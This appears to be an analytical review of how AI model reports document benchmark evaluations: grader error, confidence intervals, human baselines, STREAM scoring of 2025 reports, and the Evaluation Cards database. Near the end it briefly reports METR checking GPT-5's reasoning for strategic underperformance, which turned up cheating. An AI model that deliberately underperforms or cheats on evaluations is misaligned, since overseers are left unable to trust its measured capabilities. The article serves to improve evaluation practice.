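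The maintainers rejected some fixes that passed the tests because they didn't work or broke something else, and in those cases the tests were wrong. They rejected others for poor code quality, which the tests did not measure, so that part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions isn't strictly grading error. If a report states the scoring criteria, readers can decide whether passing the tests is close enough to what they care about.

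Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often wrote them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other working solutions. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found it in 1.

An agreement rate isn't enough when the grader is a language model, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model and human raters marked the same answers as follows.

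| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grading model and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the model's marks give a score of 62.1% and the humans' marks give 72.0%, so the automated score is almost ten points too low. The two scores would have matched at the same agreement rate if the model's errors had been equally common in both directions. A developer should publish the agreement rate, both scores and the difference between them.

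Other graders are too lenient. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared language models with expert markers on mathematical proofs and found the models too generous when an argument looked plausible or reached the right result. In two of its examples, the grader identified the student's key mistake and still gave too many marks. Graders also differed widely in accuracy, with root mean square errors of 1.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 224 solutions written by language models.

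A model grader that agrees with human experts on one kind of answer may not agree with them on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human expert as a grader on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by language models. Developers should therefore check the grader on answers from the model they are testing. The experts' highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 raw points, so a report should also show how much the experts disagreed with one another.

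A lenient grader is a bigger problem when a model can submit repeatedly. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* passed about 3% of wrong answers. If a model could submit twelve different wrong answers to such a grader, and the grader's errors were independent, at least one would pass about 32% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam. Its error rate on those short answers may well be lower, but anyone who allows many submissions and grades them with a model should publish how often the grader accepts wrong answers.

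### Which uncertainty the margin covers

A score also needs a confidence interval. For ISED's example of 83 correct answers out of 100, Wilson's formula gives about 74% to 89% (81.8% ± 7.3 points). The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 76% to 90%. The choice of formula makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when a model fails every item. For 0 successes out of 100, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while Wilson's interval runs up to 3.7%, which makes Wilson's much safer to publish for a test of dangerous abilities.

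Both formulas treat the questions as a random sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind.

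The difference comes from two sources of variation. Let *pᵢ* be the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly on any one run. *B* is the variance of *pᵢ* from question to question, and *W* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the run-to-run variation on a single question. With *n* questions and *K* independent runs of each, the variance of the average score is

for benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nK*)

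for generalized accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

In the example of 83 out of 100, *B* and *W* add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.141. One run per question can't show how that total divides. Suppose that *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.041. The 95% margins, from the simple formula, are then:

| Runs per question | These 100 questions | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.0 points | ±7.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.3 points | ±6.3 points |

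Repeating the run soon gives a precise estimate of the model's score on these questions, but it hardly improves the estimate for similar ones. However many times the tester repeats it, the margin in the last column can't fall below 6.2 points without more questions. Readers usually want to know how the model would do on new questions, so a developer who runs a test ten times and publishes "±1.3" without explanation will make most of them too confident.

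Keller and colleagues estimate these quantities with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this type is

log(*pᵢⱼ* / (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)) = *aⱼ* − *dᵢ*

where *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly, *aⱼ* is the model's ability, and *dᵢ* is the question's difficulty. "Mixed" means that the analysis treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the difficulties as random draws from a distribution.

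The team evaluated 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to plain averages but had narrower intervals, which depend on extra assumptions that a report should state. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A higher score on the test would then not be enough for a developer to claim that its model is better at questions of that kind.

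In the same analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between runs of the same question on the argument task. Extra questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the first task, and extra runs more on the second. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so a developer shouldn't use such labels as evidence that a model can answer hard questions.

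### Human baselines

Developers often interpret a model's score by comparing it with a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same test. The report should describe who took part, how many there were, how they were recruited, what time, tools and incentives they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. McCaslin and colleagues want the baseline in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper already includes it.

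Few benchmark papers describe their human baselines well. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much the conditions matter, using 153 participants and 960 questions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. The 14-point gap exaggerates the practical problem, because no benchmark creator is likely to allow people only 80 milliseconds. But even with unlimited viewing, showing the question first added 5.2 points. On one benchmark, V*, the published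 human score was 98.95%, 38 points above the best result Kang and colleagues obtained, perhaps because their participants could not zoom in on small details.

Benchmarks for agents also involve choosing what "human" means, and that choice varies widely across *ABC-Bench* and three other benchmarks. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests the use of protein design tools, *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in designing experiments, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build and improve AI agents.

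| Benchmark | Participants | Time per task | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ABC-Bench* | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python | Up to 5 hours | Barred; testers checked screenshots and compared answers with AI output |
| *ABLE* | PhD or at least five years' equivalent experience in relevant fields | 1, 4 and 2 hours for the three tasks | Barred; browser extensions blocked AI search results |
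| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers with directly related experience, at least two per task | Same limit as the AI system | Allowed for coding, barred for designing experiments and interpreting results |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task, neither of them its author | About 4 hours, not strictly enforced | Allowed: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |

The *AppSci-Bench* baseline is the score of a person working with Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used. The comparison therefore shows roughly what a person adds to the model, not whether the model matches an unaided expert. *AppSci-Bench* also compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by the agent, so readers need to know how many builds failed.

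*TasteVal* takes the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. If experts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two averages 5.6 points above a typical expert, and the best of five 11.6 points above. A model that falls short of this baseline may still outperform most of the experts. *TasteVal* also paid its participants to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began, which should make the baseline harder to beat.

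The report should also describe small differences between the test given to people and the one given to models. *ABLE* reformatted the instructions to make them easier for people to read, left them otherwise unchanged, and said so in one sentence. How people were paid should be reported too. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, which gives people a reason to finish but not necessarily to check their work. A bonus for correct answers might well have raised the human score and made the models look weaker by comparison.

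## Checklists for whole reports, and how published reports measure up

A model report has to describe the questions, environment, run settings, graders and human baseline, usually for several tests, so a developer can easily leave something out. Several groups have therefore written checklists for whole reports. Of these, STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, fits model reports most closely.

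### STREAM and its 28 criteria

STREAM's eight authors include staff of METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research centre GovAI and Stanford University. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written to analyse earlier reports. Three of them each drafted an extended version, and the team merged the drafts. The team then asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and leading AI companies for comments. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

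The standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues chose this field partly because experts have long studied chemical and biological misuse and seem to agree more than those in other fields on which capabilities would be dangerous. They expect extending STREAM to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement to be fairly simple.

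| Category | Criteria | What the report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of items, the origin and checking of the answer key, who or what graded, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompting and tools |
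| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, near-term predictions, the time allowed before release, and any notable disagreements |

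The interpretation category covers the release decision as well as the test. If a report states that staff had two days to interpret the results before release, readers may reasonably trust the conclusion less, even if the test was good.

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. On thresholds, for instance, the developer earns half a point by stating whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer also gives the score ranges, the reason for them, and whether it set them before or after running the test.

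In the sample answer for this criterion, a developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, which is what science undergraduates score on the same test, would rule out expert-level help with laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model can give such help, and would lead to further tests. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to give expert-level help, but one that passes may still be unable to.

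As with the human baseline, all of this information must appear in the model report itself. A developer may withhold hazardous details without losing credit if an independent party attests to having seen them.

All criteria carry equal weight, as in the BetterBench grades, so a report's total score is less informative than the list of criteria it missed.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, wrote the paper. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about their ChemBio tests to score, so reporting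 across the industry is probably worse than in these three.

For most tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one analyst made the initial assessment. The analysts sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections before settling the scores. The procedure was careful, but the analysts applied their own standard and accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

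They then took the best score that any test in any report achieved on each criterion. By this measure, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but the study counts 23 without explaining why. This is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to model graders, while three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there is none. Leaving out one set of grader criteria and the two for tests without a baseline gives 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. The number also varies between tests because some criteria do not apply to every test.

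| Report and test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all three reports combined | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| o3, laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The 70% describes a composite report that nobody published. The gap between it and the other rows is perhaps the most useful finding, because it shows how much the developers could improve by copying one another. For example, all three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human baseline. The o3 report documented one test much better than another, so OpenAI already knew how to supply some of what it left out.

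No report met seven of the criteria, so developers had no example to copy for these. They include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the conditions under which the developer would have reached another conclusion. The analysts suggest that developers may have worried about security, contamination or revealing commercially valuable methods. One redacted question would reveal little, so security and contamination are weak reasons for leaving out samples altogether. A full account of elicitation is harder to publish, because the details could help both attackers and competitors.

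### What later reports suggest

These scores describe practice from about a year and a half ago, before STREAM existed, so we can't tell from them whether developers have since adopted it. In October 2025, the analysts had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at some later documents, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's December 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Flash. They found very limited information on why the companies had chosen the benchmarks they reported, whether they had run others, and whether the test data overlapped with the training data. This is a general criticism, not a score, but it identifies a gap in STREAM, because none of the 28 criteria requires a developer to list the tests it ran and left out. A company could run ten benchmarks, publish only the three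 with the most reassuring results, and still document those three in full.

The 2026 reports already discussed are similarly uneven. Anthropic's June system card explains which ProgramBench tasks the company left out, as STREAM's criterion on subsets requires for full credit. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts beside its Terminal-Bench comparison, so it would fall short on the criterion for uncertainty. Neither benchmark concerns chemistry or biology, and two examples can't replace a full scoring of the current reports, but they suggest that reports still document some tests well and others thinly, as they did in 2025.

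### A database of public results

While STREAM examines one document at a time, *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, describes a website and database that collect results from many public sources, show them in a common format and mark what is missing. Developers do not have to fill in a form.

Its creators reviewed the literature, keeping 52 of 748 candidate papers, all published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from them. The team sorted these into five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation before the run, execution, lifecycle (access to the data and later maintenance), and reporting. They then dropped recommendations that can't be checked from published material, such as running a pilot, and turned the rest into 28 fields.

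Each score also includes its path from benchmark family down to metric, as in the earlier "on MATH" example, which prevents some simple errors. For example, one imported record for GPT-4o contained scores on five benchmarks and their average, and the software doesn't compare the average with scores on individual benchmarks.

The database then calculates four signals.

| Signal | How the software computes it | Finding |
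|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if any basic run setting is missing | 96.5% of 50,461 results flagged |
| Completeness | Averages how fully the 28 fields are filled in for a benchmark | Median of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks |
| Provenance | Records whether the developer or someone else reported the score | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had one reporter |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 51.9% of 181 groups with several organisations flagged |

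A "result" in the first row is one combination of model, benchmark path and metric, and several reported scores can share a combination. The paper gives the total number of reported scores as 101,843 in its abstract and 101,955 in the body. It also gives the number of interviews behind the design as 10 in some places and 12 in others. Neither discrepancy affects the findings, but the method of collection does.

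#### Missing settings

For most tests, the reproducibility check looks for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the output. For agents it also looks for the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits. One empty field is enough to flag a result:

flag(*r*) = 1 − ∏ pop(*f*, *r*)

Here pop(*f*, *r*) is 1 if the record for result *r* includes field *f*, and 0 otherwise. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% of results and the temperature for 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

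A setting may be missing from the database even though the developer published it. Many records come from leaderboards, and a program that copies only the leaderboard score will miss a temperature listed in the appendix of a model report. Among 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. *Evaluation Cards* presents this as evidence that developers document their runs worse than outsiders do. That may be true, but a figure of exactly zero more strongly suggests that the import software never filled in these fields for developers' results. The missing plans and limits in every agent test may have the same cause.

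The check is also lenient because it ignores the prompt, the random seed and the hardware, so a result can pass and still be impossible to repeat. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide for companies on the same website, says that only about 3% of scores have "complete setup documentation". That figure probably comes from the same check, in which case documentation for most tests counts as "complete" with only two settings. The 96.5% is best read as showing how rarely a score and its settings appear in the same place. Having to look elsewhere for the settings is still a problem for readers, but a smaller one than if nobody had published them.

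#### Benchmark documentation

The median of 10.7% is the most misleading of the four figures. The completeness of a benchmark *b* is

*C*(*b*) = (1/28) Σ *s*(*f*, *b*)

where *s* runs from 0 for an empty field to 1 for a full one. Three full fields out of 28 give exactly 10.7%.

Most of the descriptive fields come from the cards that Auto-BenchmarkCards generates, and the team had matched cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. In the team's GPT-5 example, completeness averaged 93% on benchmarks with a matched card and 11% on the rest. Since two thirds of the benchmarks lack a card, the median benchmark almost certainly does too, and its score mostly reflects the missing card.

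If the team matched cards to another 107 benchmarks, more than half would have one, and the median could rise from 10.7% to around 90% even if benchmark creators published nothing new. This assumes the new cards would be as full as those in the GPT-5 example. The 93% is also an unreliable measure of good documentation, because the software that writes the cards checks entries for accuracy but not thoroughness. The study of dataset repositories by Rondina and colleagues, in which people read the documentation, is better evidence that creators leave a lot out.

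#### Who reports, and how often they disagree

The finding that 98.2% of pairs had a single reporter is more reliable, but it averages over 5,816 models, many of them obscure. Well-known models attract more attention, and nineteen organisations had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 41% of the models had results from at least two organisations. Readers of a leading company's model report are therefore more likely to find an independent score than the 98.2% figure suggests, at least for a popular public benchmark.

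For scores from several organisations, the database compares the gap with the range of the metric:

(highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum) > 0.05

By this test, 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) diverged. The paper also gives a figure of 7.2% for the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter. Most of those pairs apparently had no metric that two organisations had both scored, so their scores could not diverge. The higher figure is the relevant one for a reader who has two scores and wants to know whether they are likely to agree.

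Some of the divergence is probably chance, because the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a test has. With the run-to-run variance of 0.041 per question from the earlier confidence interval example, two runs of one model with identical settings would differ by more than five points about a third of the time on a 30-question test, but only about 2% of the time on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

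Other cases may be errors in matching names. The software has to recognise different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and do the same for benchmarks and metrics. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors are independent, all three names are right about 66% of the time. Merging two different benchmarks creates false disagreements, and splitting one benchmark in two hides that several organisations reported on it. On MMLU-Pro, the database lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different sizes.

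GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 are a more convincing case. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. On 500 questions, a 14-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and without the evaluation settings nobody can tell which score to believe.

### Three other kinds of document

STREAM and the database both focus on the test and its results. Other proposals document the test method, the people who ran the evaluation, or the plan they made beforehand.

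*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes a questionnaire for describing an evaluation method once, so that many model reports can refer to it. Its five groups of questions cover who made the test and when, what it measures, what it consists of, how it works, and how reliable it is. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who the evaluators were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to submit a written plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect any data, a step called preregistration in medicine and psychology.

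| | Eval factsheet | Audit card | PREP-Eval protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A test method, whoever runs it | One evaluation and its circumstances | A whole evaluation project |
| When to complete it | Once the test exists | With the results | Before data collection and again at the end |
| Contents | 27 questions under five headings, some optional | Three principles and six features | Six phases, with registration in the third and the sixth |
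| Trials so far | Three well-known benchmarks | 20 published reports, scored from outside | Five finished studies and one invented case |
| Main weakness | Does not record a particular run | Readers can't easily verify the entries | Unsuited to very short timelines |

All three have had only limited trials. The people who proposed each one also ran its trials, and none of the trials measured whether readers understood an evaluation better afterwards. Applying PREP-Eval to finished studies can show what a plan would have contained, but not whether registering it would have changed what the evaluators reported.

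Staufer and colleagues' scores are still useful evidence about published reports. They examined 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025, by developers and outside assessors, and gave each feature 0 if absent, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

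The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on integrity. Readers would probably look to these organisations for an independent view, but the reports did not explain how the evaluators came to do the work or on what terms. An institute may have nothing to hide, and one sentence would usually be enough to explain this. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date, for instance after a certain amount of further training.

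Google DeepMind's four documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. The exact numbers do not mean much, because they come from a three-point scale and one small sample, but the spread is consistent with the later STREAM study, in which one company documented two tests very differently. A shared checklist would help most with this kind of inconsistency, because the company has already shown that it can publish the information.

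### Burden

The obvious objection to checklists is the work they require. Under STREAM, each test with a human baseline and one type of grader has 18 criteria, and the report as a whole has another five. A report on six such tests therefore needs 113 answers (6 × 18 + 5).

McCaslin and colleagues reply that many answers take only a few sentences and that a good evaluation already produces the information needed. They provide a three-page template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. Many answers can also be reused across tests, because the model version and safeguards may stay the same and a developer has to describe each threat only once. For a large company, the writing probably costs little compared with recruiting experts and running the tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder for small organisations.

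Preregistration takes more work because the team has to document its decisions throughout the project. Carro and colleagues argue that planning the analysis early keeps teams from discovering too late, for example after data collection, that they have too few items. But they concede that their protocol may be counterproductive when time is very short, as it often is before a model release. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* described a conflict between the time that evaluations need and the commercial pressure to release. A developer could avoid part of this problem by registering a plan for its standard tests once, long before any particular model is ready, and reusing it.

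*Evaluation Cards* proposes reducing the work by having software gather information that already exists. Its audit shows that the software misses whatever it can't find beside the score. The EvalEval Coalition therefore asks developers to publish each headline score with the name and version of the test software, the settings and seeds, the exact split and metric, and a stable, dated source. This list is much shorter than STREAM's. It would make scores easier to compare but would tell a reader little about whether the model is dangerous.

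### Uptake

Checklists also have a poor record of adoption. According to *Evaluation Cards*, forms that evaluators fill in by hand have historically been little used. Two exceptions are model cards, which have become a normal part of a major release, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which spread after NeurIPS introduced it in 2019. McCaslin and colleagues call that checklist perhaps the most successful of its kind.

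Conferences can require a checklist, but no similar body can require one from AI developers. STREAM consulted the companies, which may have made the standard more acceptable to them but does not commit any of them to using it. Public scoring puts some pressure on developers, especially when the scorers send drafts to the companies and publish the results side by side. It works only if somebody keeps doing it, and it would be laborious to repeat for every release, since comparing three reports took several analysts many rounds of judgement.

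The EvalEval Coalition applies the same pressure in a way that takes less work. Its website gives each model a badge such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported" and describes missing details as claims the developer deliberately did not make. That description is unfair to some developers, because many of the gaps come from the import process. A company that published its settings in an appendix may still be shown with a low percentage, and the correction appears only in a later dated version of the database.

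### Filling in the form without a good test

Because a checklist covers only the report, a company can present complete documentation as if it were evidence of a rigorous evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* calls this risk "safetywashing". Carro and colleagues similarly think factsheets can "wash questionable practices a posteriori" and give a false sense of quality.

Vague answers are part of the problem. In the *Eval Factsheets* example for the programming benchmark HumanEval, the entry for baseline models reads "Performance varies by model; prompt formatting affects performance by 10%", which names no baseline. Bordes and colleagues wrote the questionnaire and presumably wanted to show it at its best, so a hurried developer will probably do worse.

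STREAM (McCaslin et al.) tries to prevent vague answers by asking concrete questions. It asks about the question writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, where a looser checklist might ask only whether the report describes the test's development. A developer can still lie, but it can't satisfy these questions with generalities. If nobody reviewed the key, an honest developer gets credit for admitting it, and readers learn that the test is weak.

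Concrete questions do not stop a developer from leaving out tests it ran. Suppose a new model is no safer than its predecessor, and the developer runs ten independent safety tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer publishes only that test, the report could mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. A plan registered beforehand would list all ten tests, so readers could ask about the other nine.

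Registration also has weaknesses. Carro and colleagues allow private registration, which means the public can't compare the plan with the final report and has to rely on someone else who has seen both. A company could also run the tests first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers who can demand changes to the plan would discourage this, since it is awkward for a company to change the design of a test it has already finished. They also let evaluators depart from the plan if they explain why, which is sensible because a strict rule would stop a team from following up a surprising and perhaps alarming result.

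STREAM includes a modest version of the same idea in its criteria on thresholds and on the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Commitments made in advance are harder to fake than a description written after the results are in. In spring 2025, developers had only partly made such commitments. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not state how results on several benchmarks would combine to place the model at a higher or lower risk level.

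## What outside assessors cannot conclude when details are missing

Omitting a detail is harmful when a reader needs it to draw a conclusion the report seems to support. Reports from 2025 contain several such cases, and in some, other people later supplied the missing detail, which shows how much difference it made.

### Whether a new model is better than the last

In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), models troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this. SecureBio later published its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct statement, and tested both models that way. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o1 scored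 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The harder format magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose that each question has five statements and that a model judges each one independently with the same accuracy. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly would get about 35% of questions entirely right, and one that judges 85% correctly would get about 44%, so a four-point gain per statement becomes a nine-point gain per question.

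The three analysts suggest that the easier format may be saturated, though that would be a little surprising at 59%. Chance may also have played a part, but readers couldn't check because OpenAI gave no labelled confidence intervals for these scores. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format alone may not explain the drop from 59% to 44%.

OpenAI named the format it used, and it could not have cited a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published. But readers had no warning that the easier format might hide an improvement. They also had to be careful when comparing companies, because Anthropic used the harder format for Claude Opus 4.

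When a developer states exactly what it changed in a benchmark, readers can at least work out how much the change could matter. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reported its SWE-bench Verified scores from o3-mini onwards on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved 80% of the 477 would score between 76% and 81% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Readers could not have calculated that range if OpenAI had not said how many tasks it used.

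### Whether the model has reached expert level

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether it was still far below a human expert or already above one.

The analysts added expert scores that other researchers had published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score clearly below expert level can help rule out a dangerous ability, but on this evidence none of the six tests could do that.

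One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts because they took the VCT in the harder format, while Gemini took the easier one. The experts averaged 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its threshold for the test. If their scores had changed between formats in the same proportion as o3's and o1's, they would have scored roughly 30% to 37% in the easier one. That is only a rough guess, since the format that is easier for models may not be easier for people. The analysts mention the mismatch in the caption of their chart, where a hurried reader could miss it.

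Some evaluations have no human score to report. Anthropic had none for a set of "creative biology" questions, on which SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%. It compared Claude Opus 4 (0.45 ± 0.08) with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.41 ± 0.1) and treated the similar scores as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. Anthropic also warned that a series of gradual changes can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold. Five releases that each gained four points would gain 20 in total, but no single gain would be distinguishable from noise. Any report that compares a model only with its predecessors has the same problem.

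### Whether the test is relevant to the danger

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte with experience in biosecurity. Anthropic described the subject in general terms but gave no sample question. As the analysts point out, readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether it had to give a broad summary or precise technical instructions. This matters because a model that can plan bioweapons work is a more serious concern than one that only recalls facts well, which may be little more useful to an attacker than a library.

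The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. If a model got 23 of 33 right, Wilson's formula would give a 95% interval of about 53% to 83%, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to nearly half.

Opus 4's actual result was lower, at 17 of the 33 questions answered better than experts, which gives an interval of about 35% to 67%. Anthropic's threshold was 27 of 33, or 82%, so sampling error alone doesn't cast doubt on the conclusion that the model fell short. The interval would have reached the threshold only with a result of 23 or more.

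Besides sampling error, the score is subject to grading error. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers, but did not say how much the graders disagreed. It is also unclear whether the score includes ties. The threshold counted questions on which the model "matched or exceeded" experts, whereas the score counted those it answered "better than experts". This may just be loose wording, but if Anthropic left ties out of the 17, ten ties would have been enough to reach the threshold, and the report doesn't give the number of ties.

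### Why a score is low

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that safeguards blocked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that published reports often don't make clear which explanation applies. The three invented models below all score 40%, if refusals count as wrong and fall evenly across the questions.

| Model | Score with the best elicitation and no safeguards | Share of that ability the testers brought out | Questions refused | Published score |
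|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | All | None | 40% |
| B | 60% | Two thirds | None | 40% |
| C | 80% | All | Half | 40% |

Model C is the most dangerous of the three if an attacker bypasses its safeguards, and model B may become more dangerous as users learn to prompt it better. To tell the three apart, a developer has to run the test with and without safeguards, try stronger elicitation, and publish all the results.

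Turning off a model's safeguards doesn't always give the highest score. On one long virology task, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" versions of its Claude 4 models, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that the final versions scored higher. On another task, Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the work, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model for that part and said so in a note on the chart. Without these details, readers might have assumed that the published scores came from one version tested under one set of conditions.

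A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming and also revealed many cases of cheating. A reader who has only the score can't tell whether the model underperformed on purpose or cheated.

### Whether the developer picked the best result

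A developer usually trains several variants of a model before releasing one. If the developer tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high even if every variant is equally good.

Suppose that ten variants each have a true accuracy of 83%, that each answers 100 questions, and that their results are independent. The expected best score is approximately

*p* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

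where *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *c* depends on the number of variants. For ten variants *c* is 1.54. The square root is 3.8 percentage points, so chance alone adds nearly 6 points and the published score would be about 89%. With two variants, chance would add about 2 points.

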